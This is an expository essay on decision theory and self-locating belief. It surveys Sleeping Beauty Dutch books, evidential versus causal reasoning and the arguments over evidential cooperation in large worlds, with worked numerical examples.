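For causal thirders, the result holds even if the evidence varies. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015) proves that they get the highest expected total in every "additive" game. In such a game, Beauty's choice at one awakening doesn't affect what she will know or be offered at another, and her payoffs add up. The expected total therefore weights each awakening's payoff by the probability of the coin result that led to it, and a thirder's credences weight the awakenings in the same proportions.

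When the payoff from one choice depends on the others, even a causal decision theorist with perfect beliefs can do badly. In an example from Conitzer, Beauty is certain to wake on three days and presses Left or Right each time. There is no coin, and nobody disputes that each day has a probability of 1/3. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it all three times. Suppose she is sure that her choices on the other two days match each other. Pressing Right today then earns her $100 more whether those choices are Left or Right, so she always presses Right and gets $100, when always pressing Left would have earned her $200.

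A mistaken belief can even raise her expected winnings. Suppose there is a 99% chance that she is in this game and a 1% chance that she is in another, which pays $100 each time she presses Left. If she mistakenly swapped the two probabilities, she would always press Left, and her expected winnings would rise from $99 to $201. Conitzer concludes that we should be careful about judging beliefs by the money they earn.

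The results so far assume that Beauty wants the highest expected total. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects that this is a poor goal for someone who bets repeatedly with the same money. A gamble that adds 50% to her wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails has a positive expected value, but one head and one tail leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 90% of what she had. Abramowitz's Beauty maximises the long-run growth of her wealth instead. At each awakening she stakes a fraction b of it on tails at even odds. One heads experiment and one tails experiment then multiply her wealth by

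(1 − b) × (1 + b)²

This is highest when b is 1/3, and a thirder who considers each bet separately reaches the same figure when she wakes. Abramowitz proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that make her wealth grow on average cannot be Dutch-booked, and constructs a Dutch book against a halfer. The halfer first accepts a Sunday bet that doubles her wealth on tails and removes a third of it on heads. At each awakening she accepts a bet that increases her wealth by half on heads and reduces it by just under a third on tails. She ends with slightly less than her starting wealth on heads, and with about 8/9 of it on tails.

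*Sleeping Kelly* presents this as a new argument for thirders, but it depends on the same assumption as the old one. Maximising growth means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, and logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, so this is another additive game. An evidential halfer counts the tails bet twice, stakes 1/3 of her wealth like the causal thirder, and refuses the awakening bets that complete the Dutch book. An evidential thirder still double counts when the goal is growth instead of money, and stakes 3/5. One heads and one tails experiment together then multiply her wealth by only 1.02, compared with 1.19 at a stake of 1/3.

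### Halfers, and a Dutch book with coloured rooms

These results suggest that halfers should be evidential theorists. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, goes further and argues that causal decision theory (CDT) doesn't suit the problem, so 1/2 is the correct answer. One reason is that causal theorists normally hold fixed what has already happened, as in Newcomb's problem, whereas on Monday Beauty has not yet made her Tuesday choice. Another is that a causal Beauty who understood Hitchcock's scheme would refuse to take part. Zhang adds that if tails led to a hundred awakenings, Beauty would lose more and doubt CDT more.

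None of this is much of a problem for causal thirders. They hold the other choice fixed because the present one doesn't cause it, whether the other choice is in the past or the future. Monday's choice can't influence Tuesday's because the drug erases the memory of it. Causal thirders also refuse Hitchcock's second bet, however many awakenings follow tails. The problems Zhang describes arise for causal halfers.

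*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* describes a bet that wins $60 on heads and loses $40 at each of the two awakenings on tails. An evidential halfer values the bet at ½ × $60 − ½ × $80 = −$10 and refuses it. Causal halfers reply that this figure measures how welcome the news of betting would be, whereas Beauty should consider what her bet will cause. She causes only one of the two $40 losses, so they value the bet at ½ × $60 − ½ × $40 = $10 and accept it. But someone who reasons this way will lose $10 per experiment on average.

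Zhang's version of the halfer view has a further problem. It says that if Beauty learns it is Monday, her credence in heads should rise to 2/3. Conitzer notes that Kai Draper and Joel Pust found a Dutch book against halfers of this kind, whether they use causal or evidential decision theory. Suppose Beauty takes a bet on Sunday that loses 15 on heads and wins 15 on tails. After telling her that it is Monday, the researchers offer a second bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails. At a credence of 2/3 in heads, the second bet looks fair (⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 20 = 0), but the two bets together lose 5 either way. The second bet is offered only once, so taking correlation into account doesn't prevent the loss. A halfer whose credence stays at 1/2 on Monday refuses the second bet, which is one reason to prefer the minimal reference class.

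Conitzer's Dutch book also works against evidential decision theorists who use the minimal class. Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she doesn't remember Monday. A fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. The researchers offer her one bet before the experiment, and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room.

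| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Bet in each white or black room | −24 | +9 |
| Number of white or black rooms | 1 | 2 |
| Total if she accepts every bet | −2 | −2 |

She accepts the first bet, which is worth 1 on average. If she then wakes in a white room, three equally likely possibilities remain: it is Monday and tomorrow's room will be grey, it is Monday and tomorrow's will be black, or it is Tuesday and yesterday's was black. Halfers and thirders agree on this because no world contains more than one white room. There is therefore a 2/3 chance that there is also a black room. A causal theorist values the second bet at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2 and refuses it. An evidential theorist expects to make the same choice in the black room, so she values it at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = +4. She accepts it and is certain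 to lose 2 across the two bets. Before the experiment, she would have valued a policy of accepting the second bet at ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3.

She goes wrong because she counts the black room's gains but not its losses. Accepting in a black room loses money only if there is no white room, and she has ruled that out by waking in a white room. In the ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem, a causal thirder would say that evidential halfers count payoffs at other awakenings and fail to raise the probability of worlds with more awakenings, and that these two mistakes cancel. In the coloured rooms, they make only the first mistake.

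An evidential theorist could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. Beauty could even know from a brain scan that colours have no effect on how she decides. The correlation between her choices doesn't have to be perfect either. If accepting in a white room raises the probability that she accepts in a black one by c, the bet is worth −2 + 6c to her, so she will accept it whenever c is above one third.

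Memory loss isn't essential either. In another version, two women who reason alike share a bank account. One wakes only if there is a white room and the other only if there is a black one, and together they lose 2 on the same bets. Conitzer grants that a loss by a group is weaker evidence of irrationality than a loss by one person, since rational players can all do badly in a prisoner's dilemma, but these two women, unlike the players in that game, want exactly the same thing.

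Tewolde and colleagues prove that in games where a player never faces the same situation twice in one play, the two safe pairs of views lead to the same equilibria, and EDT and CDT coincide. The coloured rooms game meets this condition. The result is consistent with Conitzer's example because the paper's version of EDT links a player's choices only across situations she can't tell apart.

An agent who follows the policy that is best by the prior refuses the bet. So does an evidential agent who uses the minimal reference class and cares about the total winnings of thousands of women in separate runs of the experiment. With so many runs, someone almost certainly wakes in a white room however the coins land, so waking in one herself rules out almost nothing. The minimal class allows enough updating to hurt her only when the world is small.

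### Can causal decision theory always justify the best plan?

Giving up updating doesn't always solve the problem for evidential theorists. Causal theorists can do better by choosing the right self-locating beliefs when the only correlated choices are those of exact copies. Cooper and colleagues cite a result by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that the best plan in such cases is always consistent with CDT and the thirder's rule. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this extends to agents who are merely similar.

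They give an example with twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora takes a drug that erases her memory and has to choose twice, and her choices count as cooperation only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only Theodora cooperates and 0 if only she does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability

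F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can treat this as if Theodora ran three simulations of her before each choice, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real. With that belief, CDT permits her best plan, which is to cooperate about 88% of the time and has an expected utility of about 2.19.

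But CDT also permits her to defect every time, which is worth about 2.08. If she expects every simulation to defect, cooperating in one of them can't change a majority, and if she is real, she loses 2 by cooperating. As in Conitzer's game with three awakenings, the right beliefs don't give her a reason to leave a bad pattern that she expects to continue. The method can also fail when the other agent's behaviour jumps suddenly.

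### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

DiGiovanni accepts that evidential theorists who follow SIA will take Briggs's second bet, but denies that this counts against their beliefs. The Dutch book argument assumes that the only reason to hold a belief is that acting on it gives good results. DiGiovanni thinks beliefs are meant to describe how confident we are about the world. Someone who made only one decision in her life, and never met a bookmaker, would still have reason to believe some things more than others. Christiano allows considerations such as simplicity to shape an agent's original probabilities, and DiGiovanni sees no good reason to ignore similar considerations when the agent updates them.

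Halfers also have to accept some separation between beliefs and bets. *Bayesian Beauty* notes that many people think halfers shouldn't bet at the odds that match their credences, which makes it harder to define a credence as the odds at which someone would bet. Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, is surprised that people adjust their beliefs to bet a certain way when they could just bet that way. Beauty could think heads has a probability of 1/3 and still follow Sunday's plan.

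One critic in the comments compares SIA and EDT to two recipes for purple paint. One recipe adds red before the blue and the other adds it after, so anyone who follows both adds red twice. DiGiovanni replies that SIA concerns what to believe and EDT concerns what to do, so they aren't recipes for the same thing. This seems right about beliefs, but someone who wants her bets to make money over many experiments still has to leave out one of the two factors.

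DiGiovanni also argues that if betting results determined our beliefs, our beliefs would depend on things unrelated to the evidence. On that view, an evidential decision theorist apparently should not update, while a causal decision theorist should. Someone unsure which theory is right would have to update partly, and would have to change her opinion about the coin whenever an argument about Newcomb's problem changed her confidence in either theory.

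If avoiding Dutch books were the test of Beauty's beliefs, they would also have to depend on how much she cares about her copies. Suppose she spends her winnings at each awakening and doesn't care about the other one. An evidential thirder then values Briggs's second bet at −3.33, as a causal theorist does, and avoids the Dutch book. An evidential halfer now counts only one loss on tails and is vulnerable to Hitchcock's Dutch book. By this test, selfish evidential theorists should be thirders and altruistic ones halfers, although they have the same information about the coin.

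Refusing to update can also mean not counting the evidence at all. DiGiovanni turns Carlsmith's red-jacket example into a bet. If a coin lands heads, one random person out of ten gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in red can take a bet that, say, wins 5 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Suppose you are in red and either care only about your own winnings or doubt that the others will choose as you do.

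| | Credence in heads | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | 1/11 | −0.45 |
| Minimal-class SSA | 1/2 | +2 |

Before the jackets were handed out, a policy of accepting was worth 0.05 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25 to each person, so the updater is right to refuse. The follower of the minimal class was relying on correlated choices to supply the missing factor of ten, which they don't do here. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that evidential theorists do best with the minimal class. According to DiGiovanni, their proof assumes that people with your evidence choose as you do and that you care about their payoffs as much as your own, and both assumptions fail in such cases.

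The remaining objection is that an updater predictably loses money. DiGiovanni replies that she can prevent this if she can commit in advance. On Sunday, Beauty can see that the two bets together guarantee a loss, so she should commit to taking only the first. The second bet is then unavailable when she wakes, and EDT ranks only the available options. If she made no commitment, she wakes with evidence that favours tails and a choice that affects both awakenings, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to decide as if it were still Sunday.

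One commenter finds it odd that a correct rule should be one that almost nobody follows, since most agents would eventually commit to stop updating, and so would any agents they created. DiGiovanni answers that those agents are bound by commitments and we are not. The commenter then asks why a person shouldn't honour the commitment she would have made at fifteen if she had known about the issue. In DiGiovanni's view, what a younger self would have wanted doesn't make it a mistake to update now.

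The defence works well for bets that Beauty can anticipate. It resolves less in questions about the universe as a whole, because nobody could make a commitment before learning that they existed. Bostrom describes two theories of physics, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. If it also implies a trillion times as many philosophers, each with a separate bet for charity, then a causal theorist who follows SIA will bet on the larger universe at odds of up to a trillion to one, as will an evidential theorist who doesn't update. An evidential theorist who follows SIA, as DiGiovanni advises, will accept odds of up to a trillion trillion to one.

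## How much does your choice tell you about distant choices?

In the coloured rooms, an evidential theorist takes the losing bet only if accepting in one room raises the probability that she accepts in the other by more than a third. For the 2,000 donors with different goals, a rise of just over 0.05% is enough to favour the mixed project. Both results take the rise in probability as given. Nobody has measured it for distant strangers, and people who accept evidential decision theory disagree about whether it is large, tiny or negative.

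Suppose N other agents face a choice like yours between A and B. Let c be the difference your choice makes to the probability that each of them does A:

c = P(another agent does A, given that you do A) − P(another agent does A, given that you do B)

Expected number who act with you = N × c

c measures only how much your choice changes your estimate of what others do. If you expect 60% of strangers to give to charity when you don't give, and 60.1% when you do, then c is 0.001, even though most of them give when you do.

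### Copies, near copies and strangers who reason alike

An exact copy in exactly your situation does whatever you do, as long as neither of you decides at random, so c is 1. For near copies, c is close to 1. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes players in a game by post who differ only in trivial ways, such as a forgotten childhood memory, skill at basketball, or the font of their letters. The correlation stays strong as long as the differences don't affect anyone's reasoning.

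Strangers who share no past with you may still weigh the same arguments in a similar way. Oesterheld doubts that this often produces a strong correlation between their choices and yours, and thinks the conditions for this kind of cooperation are rarely met on Earth. The case for taking such strangers into account depends on how many there might be. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | N | c | Expected number who act with you |
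|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Near copies | 10,000 | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| Strangers who reason alike | 1 trillion | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

If each person who gives produces one unit of something you value, your gift is evidence of about a million more units, nearly all of them from people you hardly resemble. This figure is only as reliable as the estimate of c. If c were one in a trillion, those people would add only one unit.

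A very small c can describe two different situations. The FAQ *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* borrows an example from Oesterheld. A box holds a million balls, and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue. There are almost certainly about a thousand blue balls. Likewise, if you have a small and independent chance of being correlated with each of a huge number of strangers, you are almost certainly correlated with many of them. But suppose instead that there is a one in a thousand chance that all the balls are blue, and otherwise none are. The expected number is still a thousand, but there are probably no blue balls. Someone who dislikes risk, or who ignores very small probabilities, could reasonably treat the two cases differently. The FAQ accepts that the all-or-nothing case would resemble Pascal's mugging, but argues that few people should see their situation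 this way unless they are very confident in CDT.

The value of c also depends on what you already know. In another of Oesterheld's examples, you and 19 other people are deciding by post whether to cooperate. You are about to send your answer when a postal worker, whose forecasts are almost always right, tells you that 18 of the others will defect. Your own choice now gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so you have no evidential reason to cooperate. The postal worker has told the other players much the same thing, so most of them defect, and they all do worse than they would have without the information.

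When agents differ in what they know, one agent's choice can be evidence about another's without the reverse being true. If a distant superintelligence already knows what we will do, its choice gives it no new evidence about ours, though ours may still give us evidence about its choice. The FAQ considers a circle in which Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. It suggests that Alice should help Charlie, not Bob. Charlie is the person whose choice is evidence about hers. If she helps him for that reason, she has evidence that Bob is following the same rule, which would lead him to help Alice.

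### Do your desires already tell you everything?

A well-known defence of EDT also gives a reason to doubt that your choice is evidence about distant choices. In "medical" Newcomb problems, EDT seems to advise people to avoid a harmless behaviour because it is a sign of illness. Defenders reply that the hidden condition leads to the behaviour by producing a desire, which a person can already feel. Once she has taken the desire into account, acting on it gives her no further evidence of illness. By the same reasoning, if you already feel inclined to give to charity, that inclination may tell you everything that giving would about what people like you will do.

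Wilkinson replies that similar people have similar desires and also respond to them in similar ways, and you find out how you respond by choosing. Suppose you know that everyone like you feels torn between giving and keeping the money. You think it equally likely that 80% of them will give or that only 20% will. Before you choose, you expect 50% to give. If you give, the 80% hypothesis becomes four times as likely as the other, so you expect 68% to give. If you keep the money, you expect 32%. Your estimate therefore differs by 36 percentage points depending on your choice, even though you already knew about the desire.

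The objection still has some force, because people often know how they tend to respond. If you began 99% sure of the 80% hypothesis, c would be only about 0.02. But even that is large when there are millions of people, so the objection succeeds only if self-knowledge removes nearly all the evidence your choice gives about theirs. That seems unlikely for a difficult decision, since you would hardly need to deliberate if you already knew what you would do.

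### Agents who do the opposite

Some distant agents may be anti-correlated with you, so your doing A is evidence that they do B. Suppose c is one in a million for 60% of a trillion strangers and minus one in a million for the other 40%. Your giving then increases the number of strangers you should expect to give by 600,000 − 400,000 = 200,000. If the proportions were reversed, it would reduce that number by 200,000.

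Wilkinson admits that we can't tell from cosmology whether more distant agents are correlated or anti-correlated with you, but argues from experience that more are probably correlated. You know many people whose preferences and reasoning are fairly similar to yours. They often choose differently from you, but your choosing something usually isn't evidence that they will avoid it. If most distant agents were anti-correlated with you, the people you know would be a strangely unrepresentative sample. This argument is reasonable for creatures like us but weaker for minds very unlike ours, which could be the majority.

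"Evil twins", who choose as you do but want the opposite, raise a similar problem. Intelligence seems compatible with almost any goal, so there could be as many evil twins as there are agents who reason as you do and share your values. The good and bad effects of your choice would then cancel. The two numbers are almost certainly not equal, but that doesn't help unless you know which is larger. One reason to expect more agents who share your values is that you are one yourself, and you know of no evil twins. Another is that the way people make decisions is probably connected to what they value.

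The Evidentialist's Wager requires most of the people correlated with you to share your values, or at least not to oppose them. Acausal cooperation with people who have different values requires your decisions to correlate strongly with theirs. So the more closely decisions are tied to values, the stronger the case for the Wager and the less there is to gain from compromise.

### Two reasoners can disagree about the same correlation

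To estimate c, you have to predict what others will do if you choose A and what they will do if you choose B. You will choose only one, so you can never test your prediction about the other. Suppose Alice and Bob are computer programs that can read each other's code. Alice considers committing to a cooperative policy, predicts that Bob would take advantage of it, and decides against it. Bob, reading the same code, predicts that he would have cooperated in return. Alice never makes the commitment, so neither finds out who was right. They could be equally good at predicting everything that does happen and still disagree about this.

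Such disagreements can leave one agent worse off. Imperfect twins in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperate only if they put the chance of a match above 75%. If one puts it at 90% and the other at 60%, the first cooperates and gets nothing, while the second defects and gets 3. Both thought a mismatch was possible, so neither has to conclude that their estimate was wrong. We get even less feedback with distant agents, since we never see what they did.

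One reply is that reasoners who become very good at prediction may all adopt similar methods, and so may also agree about choices that nobody makes. But the pressure to agree is weak, because mistakes about those choices don't lead to failed predictions. An evidential theorist can also reply, correctly, that she needs only her own probabilities to decide. But she has less reason to make large sacrifices because of her estimate of c if it comes from mental habits that another careful thinker might not share.

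### Do you correlate mainly with people who share your values?

DiGiovanni suspects that correlations are much stronger between agents who share values. This is a reason to doubt that evidential cooperation should change what people do, even if they accept an acausal decision theory. DiGiovanni applies this suspicion to humans and early AI systems, and thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too.

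When someone who wants to reduce suffering chooses between a pure project and a mixed one, she is asking which would reduce suffering most. Her answer is good evidence about others who are asking the same question, but it may be poor evidence about people who are asking how to preserve the most knowledge.

The difference matters because, as with the 2,000 donors, your choice to compromise is also evidence that people with your own values will spend less on what you all want. In *Asymmetric ECL* (evidential cooperation in large worlds), Finnveden works out when a deal can still benefit both sides. Alice wants paperclips, and Bob, in a distant universe, wants staples. Alice could make six staples with the resources she needs for one paperclip. Bob could make one paperclip with the resources he needs for one staple. Each thinks that following a cooperative policy makes the other 10 percentage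 points more likely to do so.

If Alice and Bob are the only two agents, no deal works. But suppose there are vast numbers of agents like each of them, and that each agent's choice raises the probability for others with the same values by 20 percentage points. Let c(AB) be the difference that Alice's choice makes to the probability for each agent like Bob, and so on. If at least one side can adjust how much it gives, a deal that benefits both exists when

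[c(AB) × c(BA)] / [c(AA) × c(BB)] × combined gain > 1

The combined gain is what Bob's side receives for each unit Alice's side gives up, multiplied by what Alice's side receives for each unit Bob's side gives up. Here it is 6 × 1 = 6. The left-hand side is then (0.1 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.2) × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible.

The result depends on how strong the correlation between the two sides is compared with the correlation within each side. The number of agents on each side cancels out, because a deal can be lopsided to make up for unequal numbers. The overall strength of the correlations cancels out too, so if all four were a thousand times weaker, the result would still be 1.5, as long as there were enough agents.

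| Correlation between sides, as a share of correlation within them | Combined gain must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 9 |
| 1/10 | 100 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 |

The donors' mixed project gives the other group 3 units for each unit the donor gives up. Both groups do this, so the combined gain is 9, and the project is worthwhile only if the correlation between the groups is more than a third as strong as the correlation within them. If DiGiovanni is right that the correlation between groups is much weaker, many attractive compromises are not worthwhile. The ones that remain let people do a great deal for others while giving up very little themselves.

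Deals that do work also produce smaller gains when agents correlate more strongly with those who share their values than with those who don't. In Treutlein's model, weaker correlation with a group has the same effect as that group being rarer. Suppose two sets of values are equally common, but the correlation between the two groups is a third as strong as the correlation within each. Each side should then bargain as if 75% of agents shared its values, and the gain from a deal is only 5% with square-root returns.

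### The case against changing your priorities

In a 2023 essay, Jim Buhler accepts evidential cooperation in theory but argues that it gives people no reason to change their priorities in practice. (Buhler has since said that the essay doesn't necessarily reflect current views, and that DiGiovanni makes the case better.) Two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process evidence in similar ways, and have compatible evidence. Human beliefs depend on details such as a person's mood and who presents an argument to them, so even the same person's decisions on two different days might not be linked.

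Buhler compares this with animals. Two animals that look and behave the same are usually related, and unrelated species rarely evolve to be so similar. Likewise, agents similar enough for their decisions to be linked will mostly have a common origin, and so similar values. A few may have reached the same way of deciding by another route, but we can't predict what they value. Someone who tries to help them is more likely to waste her effort than to gain from trade.

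If correlations are fragile in general, then the correlation between people who share values is weak too, and Finnveden's condition depends only on the ratio between that correlation and the one between people with different values. Buhler therefore needs the further claim that fragility weakens the correlation between people with different values much more. The comparison with animals supports that claim only by analogy. The point about unpredictable values is harder to answer, since a strong correlation with people is no use to you if you can't work out what they want.

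### What defenders reply

Defenders of evidential cooperation accept that concrete decisions differ too much from place to place to be strongly correlated. The FAQ instead proposes a more abstract choice, a commitment to benefit the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. Agents with very different goals and resources could all consider that commitment, and the arguments for it would be much the same for each, so making it would give you evidence that they make it too. Finnveden similarly proposes choosing a general procedure for finding fair deals, because the case for using it doesn't depend on anyone's particular situation.

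One commenter on the FAQ doubts that people can make such a commitment, because intending to do something doesn't ensure that your future self will do it. When you later face a choice between an action that serves many values and one that serves your own, you will know whether your earlier resolution is controlling what you do. If it isn't, choosing the generous action is evidence about people in that concrete situation, not about everyone who once considered the abstract commitment. You could try to change your character, for instance by spending time with people who have other values, but the more specific the method, the less your decision resembles anyone else's.

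The commitment is the best answer to DiGiovanni, because it offers a reason for the choices of people with different values to be correlated. It works only to the extent that people keep it when doing so requires a sacrifice. The FAQ similarly argues that a half-hearted attempt to build cooperative AI systems is evidence that other civilisations are making half-hearted attempts too.

Finnveden has also tried to estimate how much is at stake. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, compares helping a randomly chosen civilisation achieve what it values with promoting our own values. Let f be the average overlap between our values and another civilisation's, and r the strength of our correlation with those who don't share our values, relative to those who do. Evidential cooperation then multiplies the value of helping the random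 civilisation by

1 + r × (1 − f)/f

Finnveden guesses that f is about 18% and r is about 1/3, which gives a factor of about 2.5. He calls these numbers terrible and expects more careful thought to give a factor between 1.5 and 10. If r were 1/100, the factor would be only about 1.05, and evidential cooperation would hardly matter. Finnveden and DiGiovanni therefore disagree mostly about r, and nobody has good evidence about its size.

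Some people suggest acting as if correlations were high, because our choices matter more if they are. A commenter on Finnveden's essay points out that this doesn't favour a high r. It gives you a reason to act as if your choices were correlated with those of people who aren't exact copies of you, but those people may still share your values.

### When no precise probability seems justified

All these calculations assume that c has a definite value for the person deciding, but she may feel unable to give one. Her choice could be evidence about vast numbers of agents, some helpful, some hostile and some too strange for her to imagine, and she may have no idea how it all balances out.

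One way to represent this is with imprecise credences, which are sets of probabilities instead of single ones. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit by acting generously. There are a million distant agents, and each one who also acts generously gives her 1 unit. She can say only that c, after allowing for anti-correlated agents, is between −0.00001 and 0.00003. Compared with refusing, the act is then worth between −11 and +29 units. At the middle of the range it is worth +9 and she should do it, but she may think that picking the middle would be arbitrary.

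A permissive rule allows any option unless another is better on every probability in the set, so she may either act generously or refuse. The rule does not treat the two options as equally good. If it did, any small improvement to one of them would settle the choice. But halving what she gives up by acting generously only moves that act's range to between −10.5 and +29.5, and both options are still allowed.

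A cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. If refusing is worth 0 for certain, she should refuse, because the generous act might be worth −11. But refusing is also evidence about distant agents, so it may not be a safe option. She could instead set aside the effects she has no settled view about and decide on the rest. She would then refuse, because the only remaining effect is the 1 unit she would lose by being generous.

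The FAQ argues that this kind of uncertainty is not a special problem for evidential cooperation. If distant choices are correlated with ours, everything we do has unpredictable acausal effects, including ordinary charity work. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks they can escape the problem by ignoring cooperation, but it makes the problem larger, since those effects could leave ordinary decisions unsettled too. Another response is to act as if the world were small and had no acausal effects, because that is the only case in which we know what to do. The FAQ objects that anyone who always assumed away whatever left them clueless would have to accept many other uncomfortable wagers.

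Imprecise credences can still settle the choice. If the agent could narrow c to between 0.000002 and 0.00003, the generous act would be worth between +1 and +29, so she should do it. If there were only a thousand distant agents, the original range for c would make the act worth between −1.01 and −0.97, so she should refuse. With a million agents, the original range leaves the choice open, because the large population multiplies her uncertainty about c as well as c itself.
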